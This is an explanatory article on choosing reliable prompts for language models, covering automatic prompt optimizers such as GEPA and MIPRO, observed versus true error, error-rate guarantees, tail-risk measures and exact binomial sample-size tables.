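# Selecting Reliable Prompts for Language Models: Statistical Guarantees and Repeated Trials

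## How language models write prompts and why the results vary

Prompt selection is the task of choosing, from several candidate prompts, one that leads a language model to make few enough errors for practical use. A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the instruction placed before the material it works on. The same model will translate, summarise or classify depending on the prompt. Until about 2022, people mostly wrote prompts by hand and improved them by trial and error. Models now write them too, and can produce dozens at a time, and much of the work has shifted from writing prompts to finding out which ones are reliable.

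### Prompts, executions and loss

A shop might want a model to sort customers' messages into five categories: billing, delivery, returns, account and other. The prompt is the fixed text that the shop puts before every message, such as "Assign this message to one category and reply with the category name only", followed by the five categories. An input is one message, such as "You charged me twice for the same order." The model reads the prompt and the message together and produces an output, which in this case should be "billing".

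To grade that output, the shop needs a label, which is the category a person has already given the message, and a rule for comparing the output with the label. The choice of rule matters because exact matching would fail the reply "This is a billing issue" even if a human reader found it sensible. An execution is one run of the model on one prompt and one input, followed by grading.

With pass/fail grading, an execution has a loss of 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails. Statisticians call this 0-1 loss. Tasks without a single right answer, such as summarising, often use finer grades, so the loss can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

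### Writing candidates from examples

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five solved examples of a task and had them guess the instruction behind the examples. The prompt begins with a story in which somebody gives a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writes an output for each. The five input-output pairs follow, and the text breaks off at "The instruction was". Because a language model continues text, it completes the sentence with an instruction. For the shop, the pairs would be five messages with their categories, and the continuation might be "to name the department that should handle each message".

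Honovich and colleagues then tested each instruction by giving it to a model without any examples and running the model on 100 inputs that had not been used to write the instruction. They called the average score execution accuracy. Across 24 small language tasks, instructions written by the largest InstructGPT, OpenAI's leading model at the time, averaged 43.6%, while instructions that people wrote from the same kind of examples averaged 66.4%.

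Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned this into a selection procedure, Automatic Prompt Engineer. They called the unfinished-text method forward generation, because the model writes from left to right and the instruction therefore has to come last. (Their "reverse" method uses models that can fill a gap in the middle of a text.) The procedure runs as follows:

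1. Put a few solved examples into the template and sample many continuations. These form the candidate pool.
2. Run every candidate on a small random subset of the labelled examples and record its score.
3. Drop the low scorers and run the survivors on fresh examples, so that most of the computing goes to promising prompts.
4. Score the few that remain on the whole training set and return the one with the highest score.

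Accuracy rose as Zhou and colleagues increased the pool from 4 candidate instructions to 128, with diminishing returns, and they chose 50 as the default. Asking the model for variations on the best candidates added little. The selected instructions matched or outperformed human-written ones on all 24 of Honovich and colleagues' tasks, so generating many instructions and testing them closed most of the gap from a few months earlier.

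The instructions had to be tested because even the bad ones read well. For the task of forming plurals, InstructGPT produced "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "box". For antonyms, it produced "Reverse the input". Five examples may be too few to determine the task. For example, if all the billing messages among the shop's five mention an invoice, the instruction "answer billing when the message mentions an invoice" fits them. On the harder task of picking out the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter, Zhou and colleagues found that half of the generated instructions were off-topic.

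### How current optimizers propose and keep prompts

Later systems give the model that writes prompts more information and use better search methods. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the forerunner of the widely used MIPROv2. MIPRO gives the model that writes instructions a summary of the data, a description of the program the prompt belongs to, worked examples, and earlier prompts with their scores. It also collects demonstrations, or solved examples to include in the prompt, by running the program on training inputs and keeping the runs that scored well. It then tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches and uses a statistical model of the results to predict which combinations are likely to score well. MIPRO periodically tests the leading combinations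 on the full training set, and it finally returns the best of those tested this way.

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave diagnosis a bigger role. It starts by running a seed prompt on a small batch of inputs. A model then reads the record of those runs, including the scores and any error messages, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA draws the next parent from the prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation input, so a prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it does well where others fail. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

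All of these methods end by picking the highest observed score, and a score that wins a contest tends to be too high.

Prompts still need to be tested by running them, even when better models write them. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompts that lower performance without contradicting the task. One prompt it found surrounds an ordinary request to answer in a certain format with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving an answer. A person reading the prompt would find it odd but probably wouldn't expect such a large drop.

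### Observed error and true error

Suppose the shop runs one prompt on 100 labelled messages and 8 executions fail. The observed error is 8%, which is a fact about those 100 executions. The shop cares about messages that customers have not written yet. The true execution error is the expected loss on inputs drawn from the intended use, and with pass/fail grading it is the probability that a future execution fails. Write $\lambda$ for the prompt, $\ell_i(\lambda)$ for its loss on the $i$-th of $n$ executions and $\ell(\lambda)$ for its loss on a fresh one. Then

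$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\lambda),\qquad R(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\lambda)\right],$$

where $\hat R$ is the observed error and $R$ the true one. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, call a prompt reliable when $R(\lambda)\le\alpha$, for a tolerance $\alpha$ that the user picks; a separate number, $\delta$, limits the wrong approvals of the testing procedure. Nobody can compute $R$, so any judgement about reliability has to go through $\hat R$.

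$\hat R$ varies by chance for two reasons. First, the sample of inputs may happen to contain many messages that are hard to classify, or very few. Second, models usually generate each word with some randomness, so the same message about a late parcel and a refund may be classified as "delivery" on one run and "returns" on the next. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, therefore define the quality of a prompt as an average over both inputs and sampled responses.

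The two routes respond to different remedies. Suppose the shop draws $K$ messages at random and runs the prompt $M$ times on each, and let $q$ be the probability that the prompt fails on a given message. The variance of the observed error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{K}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{KM}.$$

The left-hand term comes from sampling the messages, and the right-hand term comes from the model's variation. Repeating the same messages raises $M$, which shrinks only the right-hand term.

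Suppose a prompt has a true error rate of 10% because it always fails on one kind of message, which makes up a tenth of the traffic, and never fails on anything else. If 100 messages are run ten times each, the estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the same as if each message were run only once. Running 1,000 different messages once each also takes 1,000 executions, but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.95 points. If every message instead had the same 10% chance of failing, both designs would give about 0.95 points. Repeated runs on the same inputs help show how consistent a prompt is, but they are a poor substitute for testing more inputs.

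### Gains, losses and coin flips

Published results for prompt optimization are mixed, even in papers that introduce an optimizer. Agrawal and colleagues reported that, with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.23% to 54.85%. It also raised the score on HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, from 42.33% to 62.33%. In the same experiments, MIPROv2 lowered the AIME score from 27.33% to 20.00%, though that is only about two problems out of 30. A GEPA variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search lowered the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 36.90% to 28.23%.

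Gao and colleagues have a good explanation for at least part of this. They sampled 128 responses per question for each of 16 prompts, then split the variation in scores into real differences between prompts and noise from sampling. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench-style questions but smaller on AIME. GEPA's results with Qwen3-4B fit this pattern. It raised the IFBench score from 35.03% to 39.12%, while the AIME 2025 score barely changed, at 46.87% against 47.03%. Adding more AIME questions to the training set did not help the search, because different prompts did best on different questions, and the candidates had nearly the same true error when averaged over many questions.

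In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of 72 optimization runs ended with a lower score than the model got without an optimized prompt. They ran six optimization methods, including Automatic Prompt Engineer, three times on each of four tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-tier model from Anthropic. Each method could evaluate about 100 candidate prompts using 20 training questions, and the best prompt from each run was then tested on 100 other questions.

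All six methods did beat the baseline on average on one task, HelpSteer2, scoring between 69.3 and 74.8 against the baseline's 68.0. In this task, the model has to grade answers against a rubric and return its grades in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can produce JSON but writes free-form prose unless told otherwise, and every method that reached 74 points produced a prompt telling it to use the format. The other three tasks accept free-form text, and the best method on each gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

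The 49% counts every run that fell below the baseline, however small the loss, and most losses were small. Averaged over repeats, the largest was 3.8 points and no other exceeded 1.3. The "coin flip" description also combines HelpSteer2, where optimization worked, with three tasks where there was nothing to gain and optimization did slightly worse than no optimization. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 runs fell below the baseline, which the averages make plausible, then the other three tasks produced 35 losses in 54 runs, or nearly two in three.

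Zhang and colleagues blame the training set, whose 20 questions are too few to rank candidates, and overfitting, in which a search picks up quirks of its training questions. Some methods scored up to 5.6 points higher in training than in the test. A companion experiment shows how much scores can depend on which questions are drawn. The researchers tried 100 combinations of prompts for two-step systems on 30 questions. Question difficulty accounted for between 19% and 91% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt for either step always accounted for less than 1%.

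Zhang and colleagues suggest a small test before any optimization: write 10 to 20 candidates, try them on 20 questions, and go on only if the best gains more than 2 points. That rule separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but four tasks are weak evidence for a threshold, and the best of 20 prompts on 20 questions can easily gain 2 points by luck. Whether optimization helps on a task also depends on the model. On HelpSteer2, only one of the six methods helped Amazon's Nova Lite. On Feedback-Bench, four helped Nova Lite, but only one helped Haiku. They tested no frontier model.

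Optimization can also make a prompt much worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from its official seed prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The seed's output format wrongly put the field for the final answer before the field for the working, so the model, which writes from left to right, had to state the answer before doing the calculation. With a well-formed seed, accuracy is about 85%.

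GEPA never repaired the order of the fields. The model that diagnosed failures repeatedly proposed better arithmetic, more step-by-step instructions or a clearer format, which were reasonable suggestions but missed the cause. Liu and colleagues sorted the diagnoses from two different models by type, and none concerned field order. GEPA's selection rule did not prevent the fall either. The seed stays in the pool, so a worse prompt can replace it only by scoring at least as well on the validation set, but that score, like any observed error, can differ from the true error. Liu and colleagues were presenting a rival optimizer, which reached 87.57% from the same seed, so they had reason to look for a case that GEPA handles badly. One defective seed can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an optimized prompt can be worse than the one it started from.

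Similar reversals occur in commercial work. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) compared GEPA with their own optimizer on five business tasks at the software company UiPath. GPT-5 both rewrote the prompts and carried out the tasks. GEPA raised the mean score over five trials from 57.3% to 90.3% on insurance claim histories, but lowered it from 83.7% to 73.3% on questions about products. The 95% confidence intervals for the product questions do not overlap, so chance in the test runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

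One of the five tasks was customer support triage, which is similar to the shop's sorting problem. Every revision that either optimizer tried disrupted the system's tool calls, so both returned the original prompt, which scored 75.5%. When GPT-4.1 Mini did the triage instead, Dumitrescu and colleagues' optimizer chose a new prompt, and the score fell from 79.8% to 76.3%.

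## Stating how much error is acceptable

A triage prompt that scores 76.3% may be good enough for one company and useless for another. Before testing any prompt, the user has to decide what counts as a failure, which inputs matter, how many failures are acceptable, and how often the test may pass a bad prompt. Someone who decides after seeing the scores can usually find a requirement that a favourite prompt meets.

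### The loss and the inputs

A test can only certify what the loss measures. Pass/fail grading suits the shop, since a message either reaches the right department or doesn't. Other uses need other losses, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) mentions safety violations, factual errors, delay and cost in dollars. Most tests need a loss with a known maximum, which the user can rescale to run from 0 to 1. If a higher score is better, the user reverses the score to get a loss. For summaries, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 minus the ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

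A small change in the loss can change the requirement a lot. Programmers often grade code generation by pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, all ten fail on about 3% of tasks. The same prompt therefore has a loss of about 3% under pass@10 and 70% for a user who sees a single attempt. Pass@10 makes sense for a system that can run the tests and keep a program that passes.

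The true error is an average over the intended use, so that use needs a definition too. Zollo and colleagues' basic guarantees assume that the labelled inputs are independent draws from the population of inputs the prompt will be used on. They also assume that the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, stays the same in testing and in use. If the shop certifies a prompt on December's messages, when customers mostly ask about parcels, the guarantee does not cover months with a different mix of questions.

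The user must also decide what counts as one input. If a few traders send hundreds of messages each, an average over messages mostly reflects those traders, whereas an average over customers gives each customer the same weight.

### The tolerance and the reliable set

The tolerance $\alpha$, the highest execution error the user accepts, divides the candidate pool $\Lambda$ into reliable and unreliable prompts. The reliable set is

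$$\Lambda^{\mathrm{rel}}=\{\lambda\in\Lambda : R(\lambda)\le\alpha\}.$$

Suppose five prompts have true error rates of 4%, 9%, 12%, 18% and 26%. All but the last are reliable with $\alpha=0.2$, but only the first two are with $\alpha=0.1$.

One way to choose $\alpha$ is to compare the cost of using the model with the cost of paying a person. Suppose the shop pays a person 30 cents to sort a message, and correcting a misrouted message costs 2 euros. If the person makes no mistakes and the model costs almost nothing to run, the model is cheaper as long as its error rate is below 0.30/2, or 15%. The shop may want a stricter tolerance to keep its customers happy, but then fewer prompts will qualify. Prompts with error rates near the limit are also hard to certify. The prompt with an 18% error rate is reliable at $\alpha=0.2$, but a short test can seldom distinguish it from one with a 21% error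 rate.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, give an example with 100 generated prompts for judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They set the error limit at $\alpha=0.2$, so a reliable prompt misjudges at most one review in five. Among the prompts judged reliable, they preferred the shortest, because users often pay by the length of the text.

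### The failure probability

A test works from a sample, and a bad prompt can get a lucky one. The failure probability $\delta$ limits how often this may lead to a wrong approval. For a procedure that approves a single prompt $\hat\lambda$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\right)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the certification data. $\alpha$ describes how a prompt performs in use, and $\delta$ describes the procedure that approved it. Lowering $\delta$ means that approving a prompt requires stronger evidence, but does not improve the prompts themselves.

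Setting $\delta=0.1$, often called "90% confidence", means that if the shop repeated the whole exercise many times, with fresh labelled messages each time, it would approve an unreliable prompt in at most 10% of the repetitions. The limit on the prompt's error rate is set separately, by $\alpha$, so 90% confidence doesn't mean that the prompt sorts 90% of messages correctly.

The guarantee also does not mean that the prompt now in use has a 90% chance of being reliable. That prompt's true error is a fixed number, and how confident one should be that the prompt is reliable depends on the quality of the pool. If every candidate is unreliable, the procedure may still approve a prompt in up to 10% of repetitions, and every such approval is wrong. If most candidates have error rates far below $\alpha$, nearly every approval is right. The guarantee does not establish whether a better prompt exists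 or whether the approved one works equally well for everybody, as Farzaneh and Simeone point out.

The real rate of wrong approvals can be well below $\delta$. Farzaneh and Simeone randomly split a set of clothing images 100 times, and each time used a formal test at $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$ to choose the settings of an image classifier. The chosen settings exceeded the tolerance in 3% of the runs. But a test that rarely approves bad candidates also tends to reject good ones.

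### Mistakes in a certified set

A procedure that tests many prompts returns a certified set $\hat\Lambda$, which can contain several mistakes or none. Three rates describe how good the set is. Write $U$ for the unreliable prompts in the pool and $|\cdot|$ for the number of prompts in a set. The family-wise error rate (FWER), the false discovery rate (FDR) and the true positive rate (TPR) are

$$\mathrm{FWER}=\mathbb{P}\left(|\hat\Lambda\cap U|\ge 1\right),\quad
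\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat\Lambda\cap U|}{\max\{1,|\hat\Lambda|\}}\right],\quad
\mathrm{TPR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat\Lambda\cap\Lambda^{\mathrm{rel}}|}{|\Lambda^{\mathrm{rel}}|}\right].$$

Suppose the shop tests 40 prompts, of which 15 are truly reliable, and certifies ten. Nine of the ten are reliable and one isn't, so a family-wise error has occurred. The unreliable share of the certified set is 1/10, and the procedure has found 9 of the 15 reliable prompts, or 60%.

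FWER, FDR and TPR average these results over repetitions with fresh data. Suppose a procedure certifies ten prompts every time. In 80% of repetitions all ten are reliable, and in the other 20% exactly one is unreliable. The FWER is then 20%, but the FDR is 20% × 1/10 = 2%. With $\delta=0.1$, the procedure meets an FDR requirement but fails an FWER requirement.

Which rate to control depends on how the shop uses the certified set. The FDR is the chance that a prompt drawn at random from the set is unreliable, but people seldom choose at random. If the shop always deploys the shortest certified prompt, and the unreliable prompt is always the shortest, it will deploy an unreliable prompt in 20% of repetitions despite the FDR of 2%. A limit on the FWER also limits the chance of deploying an unreliable prompt, however the shop chooses from the set.

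Farzaneh and Simeone prove this result for the FWER, but their film-review experiment controls the FDR at 0.1 and then deploys the shortest certified prompt. The FDR guarantee applies to the set of certified prompts and doesn't carry over to that one prompt. FDR control makes more sense when many certified prompts are used, such as a different one for each of ten product lines, and an occasional bad one is acceptable. In return for tolerating some bad prompts, it usually certifies more prompts than FWER control.

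Definitions of the FDR also differ. Farzaneh and Simeone count the unreliable share as zero when the certified set is empty, which is why their formula contains $\max\{1,|\hat\Lambda|\}$. Zecchin and colleagues average only over the repetitions in which the procedure certifies something. Their version, which statisticians usually call the positive false discovery rate, equals Farzaneh and Simeone's divided by the probability that the certified set is non-empty, so it is never smaller.

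Zecchin and colleagues say that controlling the FWER also controls the FDR, which is true if empty sets count as zero. The unreliable share is then at most 1, and it is above 0 only when a family-wise error has occurred, so its average can't exceed the FWER. But the definition in their paper excludes empty sets, and the claim doesn't hold for it. If every candidate is unreliable and the FWER is 10%, every non-empty certified set consists entirely of unreliable prompts, so the FDR under their definition is 100%. The two definitions nearly agree when the procedure almost always certifies something, and differ most when few candidates are reliable.

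### When no prompt passes

A certified set can legitimately be empty, since a procedure that approves no prompts can't approve a bad one. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced the approach of testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its error exceeds $\alpha$. Its guarantee concerns the largest true error in the certified set. The paper defines this error as minus infinity for an empty set, so an empty set always meets the guarantee.

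An empty set may mean that no candidate is reliable, or that the sample was too small to show that one is. The shop can then label more messages, write better prompts, switch to a stronger model or keep sorting by hand. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt, by contrast, always produces a prompt to deploy, even when no candidate is fit for use.

A procedure that always returned an empty set would satisfy any limit on the FWER or FDR but be useless, so Zecchin and colleagues also compare procedures by their true positive rate. Researchers can estimate that rate in experiments with plenty of extra data, but the shop can't calculate it for its own pool without knowing which prompts are reliable.

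### When average error is the wrong requirement

An average counts all failures equally. Suppose one of the shop's prompts misfiles 8% of messages, always by confusing deliveries with returns. Another misfiles only 5%. For 3% of messages it makes the same mistake, and for 2% it files a report of a hacked account under "other". If confusing deliveries with returns costs 1 euro and missing a hacked account costs 10, the second prompt costs 23 cents per message and the first costs 8, even though the second has the lower error rate.

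Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work in banking and insurance, handle such cases in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* by running a prompt many times and sorting the responses into outcomes. They add up the observed shares of the undesirable outcomes. Where they can put a cost $C_i$ on each outcome, they also calculate the expected loss $\sum_i \hat p_i C_i$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of responses with outcome $i$. To use this loss in a formal test, the shop would divide each cost by the largest one.

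Serious mistakes are often rare, and a finite sample may miss them, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge. A mistake that happens on average once in 500 executions has a 67% chance of not appearing in 200.

An average can also hide a group of users who get most of the failures. If 90% of messages are in English, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are in Polish, with an error rate of 42%, the overall error rate is 6%. The prompt is then reliable at $\alpha=0.1$ even though it is of little use to Polish customers. The shop could set a separate limit for each language if it records the language and has enough labelled messages in each.

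Sometimes a prompt must meet several limits at once, for example on wrong categories, replies in the wrong format and delay. It is then reliable only if every loss is within its own tolerance, $R_l(\lambda)\le\alpha_l$ for all $l$. A prompt that meets one limit may still break another. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of a wireless base station that had to keep the average delay below 10 milliseconds for one class of traffic and below 12 for another. When they certified settings on the 10-millisecond limit alone, the chosen setting broke the 12-millisecond limit in 83% of runs. When they certified on the 12-millisecond limit alone, it broke the 10-millisecond limit in 87%. Testing both limits together kept both delays under control.

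### Limits on the worst outputs and on inequality

Prompt Risk Control, a method by Zollo and colleagues, certifies prompts on measures other than the average. They distinguish between loss, the score of one output, and risk, which summarises the losses over the whole population, for example by their average.

Consider two prompts for writing summaries, each run on ten inputs. The even prompt has a loss of 0.2 on every input. The uneven prompt has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

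| Risk measure | Meaning | Even prompt | Uneven prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value at risk (VaR), β = 0.8 | Smallest loss that at least 80% of outputs do not exceed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), β = 0.8 | Average loss of the worst 20% of outputs | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality of losses, from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (a few outputs bear everything) | 0 | 0.6 |

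VaR does not show the difference between these prompts because, unlike CVaR, it does not account for how bad the outputs beyond the cut-off are. Zollo and colleagues' method can also limit the gap between two groups, such as the difference in median loss between men and women.

These measures need graded losses. With pass/fail grading, VaR is 0 if the error rate is at most $1-\beta$ and 1 otherwise, so limiting VaR is the same as limiting the error rate. The Gini coefficient then equals 1 minus the error rate, so it improves as the prompt gets worse. The shop could still use the measures by treating each customer as one input and the share of that customer's messages that go astray as the loss.

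The method starts by running every candidate on the certification data and sorting its losses from smallest to largest. This gives the observed quantile function $\hat Q(\beta)$, the loss that a share $\beta$ of the outputs do not exceed. Because the sample may be luckier than the population, the method replaces this curve with a higher one that lies above the true curve $Q$ with high probability. The simplest such bound, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, reads the observed curve a little further to the right:

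$$Q(\beta)\le\hat Q(\beta+\varepsilon)\ \text{ for all } \beta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 outputs and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.055, so the bound on the loss at the 92.5% mark is the observed loss at the 98% mark. With 200 outputs, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.087, which pushes the second mark past 100%, so the only bound left is the largest possible loss. The Berk-Jones bound, which Zollo and colleagues use in their chat experiment, is tighter in the tail. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that limiting the loss on the worst outputs takes a large sample with any bound, because a sample contains few of these outputs.

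The bound holds for all $\beta$ at once, so the same raised curve can be used to bound many measures. The mean, VaR and CVaR are all weighted averages of $Q$, and applying the same weights to the raised curve gives an upper bound on each. The Gini coefficient and group differences also need a lower curve. The method certifies the prompts whose bound is below $\alpha$. With a correction for the number of prompts, the probability that any certified prompt exceeds $\alpha$ on the chosen measure is at most $\delta$, which is FWER control for that measure. The user can then choose among the certified prompts by another score, even one computed on the same data.

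Zollo and colleagues tried this on a chatbot, Google's Flan-T5-XXL, with 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 user queries. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each reply, and a separate model scored its helpfulness. They required at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity of at most 0.05, with $\delta=0.05$. On held-out queries, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score failed this requirement, while the most helpful certified prompt met it. The two prompts are similar. One asks the chatbot to be accurate, wise and friendly, and the other asks it to be positive, knowledgeable and kind. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the "friendly" prompt and refused under the "kind" one.

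The limit is weaker than the roller-coaster example suggests. A chatbot that sends 10,000 replies a day could send 750 highly toxic ones and still meet the limit. The classifier also sees only the reply, not the question. In another sample from the same model, a user asks how to poison a water supply, and the chatbot politely offers to help. The reply is dangerous but contains no insult or obscenity, so a toxicity score is a poor way to catch it.

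For medical summarization, Zollo and colleagues had Falcon-40B condense patients' questions for doctors and required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33, using 500 inputs. The prompt with the best average ROUGE score was not the one with the most even losses, so the user had to give up some average quality to make losses more equal. The Gini coefficient has the advantage of needing no data on patients' sex or ethnicity. But a low coefficient only shows that losses are similar, and a prompt that fails everybody equally scores a perfect 0. Zollo and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the certified prompt with the best average score.

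Their code experiment used a single prompt, so it involved no prompt selection. They calculated an upper bound on CodeLlama-7b's average pass@10 loss from 500 programming tasks at a time. Over 100 repetitions, the better of two bounds stayed close to the error on the remaining tasks. Developers who already run a benchmark can get such a bound without extra executions.

All three models date from 2022 or 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the experiments are poor evidence of how often models now write toxic replies or broken code. The statistical methods work on any model's outputs, but the bounds are useful only if the model does well enough on the chosen loss. When Zollo and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise news articles, the losses were around 0.8 to 0.85, and the bounds were too close to 1 to be informative. The losses may have been high partly because ROUGE measures word overlap,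 and a good summary can share few words with the reference. Even a tight bound applies to the population as a whole and is not a guarantee for any individual user.

The later paper *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly rather than through a high-probability bound. Its method works only for losses that move in one direction as the user adjusts a parameter, such as the threshold at which a system refuses to answer. Prompts in a pool have no natural order, so the method doesn't directly apply to choosing among them.

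## How many executions it takes to judge one prompt

Suppose the shop has settled its loss, its tolerance $\alpha$ and its failure probability $\delta$, and has chosen one prompt without looking at the certification data. It draws $n$ labelled messages at random, runs the prompt once on each and counts the failures. The required $n$ depends mostly on how far the prompt's true error is below $\alpha$. The shop needs a different calculation if it picks the best of many prompts on the same data or stops as soon as the results look good.

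### The exact test for pass/fail grading

If the prompt's true error is $R$, each execution fails with probability $R$, and the number of failures $S$ follows a binomial distribution. The shop wants to rule out that $R$ exceeds $\alpha$. It therefore calculates how often a prompt with an error of exactly $\alpha$ would produce $S$ failures or fewer:

$$p=\sum_{j=0}^{S}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

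This is the exact binomial p-value, and the shop approves the prompt if $p\le\delta$. Let $c$ be the largest number of failures for which the sum is at most $\delta$, so that $p\le\delta$ exactly when $S\le c$. A prompt with an error of exactly $\alpha$ passes with probability at most $\delta$, and a worse prompt passes even less often because it fails more often. This holds for any $n$ without approximation. Farzaneh and Simeone define p-values in general by the property that, if the prompt is unreliable, the chance of a p-value of $u$ or less is at most $u$, for every $u$ between 0 and 1.

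The model stops being cheaper than a person at a 15% error rate, so the shop sets $\alpha=0.15$. For the prompt that failed on 8 of 100 messages, the p-value is 0.027, so the shop can approve it at $\delta=0.05$. The p-value is the probability that a prompt with a true error rate of exactly 15% would fail on 8 or fewer of 100 messages, not the probability that the tested prompt is unreliable.

The same calculation can give an upper bound on the error rate instead of a yes-or-no decision. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate $U$ at which the probability of $S$ or fewer failures is exactly $\delta$. For 8 failures in 100 and $\delta=0.05$, it is 14.0%. The p-value is at most $\delta$ exactly when $U\le\alpha$, so the bound and the test always agree.

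With no failures, the equation for the bound simplifies to $(1-U)^n=\delta$, so $U=1-\delta^{1/n}$. Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 13.9% at 95% confidence. The bound is this high because a prompt that fails on one message in seven has an almost 5% chance of handling 20 messages without a failure.

Turning the equation round gives the fewest executions that can certify a prompt, which is the smallest $n$ with $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$:

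| Tolerance α | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small tolerances $\alpha$, the number of executions is close to $3/\alpha$ at $\delta=0.05$ and $2.3/\alpha$ at $\delta=0.1$. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the number of executions, while cutting $\alpha$ tenfold multiplies it by about ten.

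These minimums assume that no execution fails. Allowing one failure at $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ raises the number of executions needed from 59 to 93. A prompt's true error rate must also be well below the tolerance for it to have a good chance of finishing without a failure. With a true error rate of 1%, a prompt completes 59 executions without a failure only 55% of the time.

### The cost of a narrow margin

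A test that reliable prompts usually fail is of little use, so the shop should also decide how often it wants them to pass. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. The table gives the smallest exact test with at least 80% power at $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$.

| True error of the prompt | Executions | Failures allowed | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
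| 1% | 11 | 0 | 90% |
| 5% | 25 | 2 | 87% |
| 10% | 63 | 8 | 83% |
| 15% | 264 | 44 | 80% |
| 18% | 1,750 | 328 | 80% |

All five prompts are reliable, but certifying the last takes 28 times as many executions as certifying the one with a 10% error. A normal approximation shows why:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.28\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+0.84\sqrt{R(1-R)}}{\alpha-R}\right)^2.$$

The numbers 1.28 and 0.84 come from $\delta=0.1$ and 80% power. The margin $\alpha-R$ is in the denominator and the fraction is squared, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of executions needed. The approximation gives 59 and 1,747 executions for the prompts with errors of 10% and 18%, slightly below the exact figures.

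Because failures come in whole numbers, adding an execution can lower the exact test's power. With 66 executions, the test still allows only 8 failures, and the chance of approving the prompt with a 10% error rate falls to 79%. Calculating the power for a few nearby values of $n$ helps in choosing one.

The shop doesn't know the true error, so it has to guess which row applies, for example from a small trial on other messages. A wrong guess doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can waste the test. If the shop plans for a 10% error and runs 63 messages, a prompt with an 18% error passes only 18% of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is unreliable.

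### Graded losses

The binomial test needs a loss of 0 or 1. For losses anywhere in between, the simplest replacement uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the observed average falls a distance $t$ below the true one to $e^{-2nt^2}$. The resulting p-value is

$$p=\exp\left(-2n(\alpha-\hat R)^2\right)\quad\text{if }\hat R<\alpha,$$

and 1 otherwise. It needs only independent losses with a known range, but it makes no use of anything else about them. For 8 failures in 100 at $\alpha=0.15$, Hoeffding's p-value is 0.375, against 0.027 for the exact test, and its 95% upper bound is 20.2% instead of 14.0%. The difference grows as the tolerance shrinks. With no failures and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's test needs 600 executions instead of 59 for $\alpha=0.05$, and about 1.5 million instead of 2,995 for $\alpha=0.001$.

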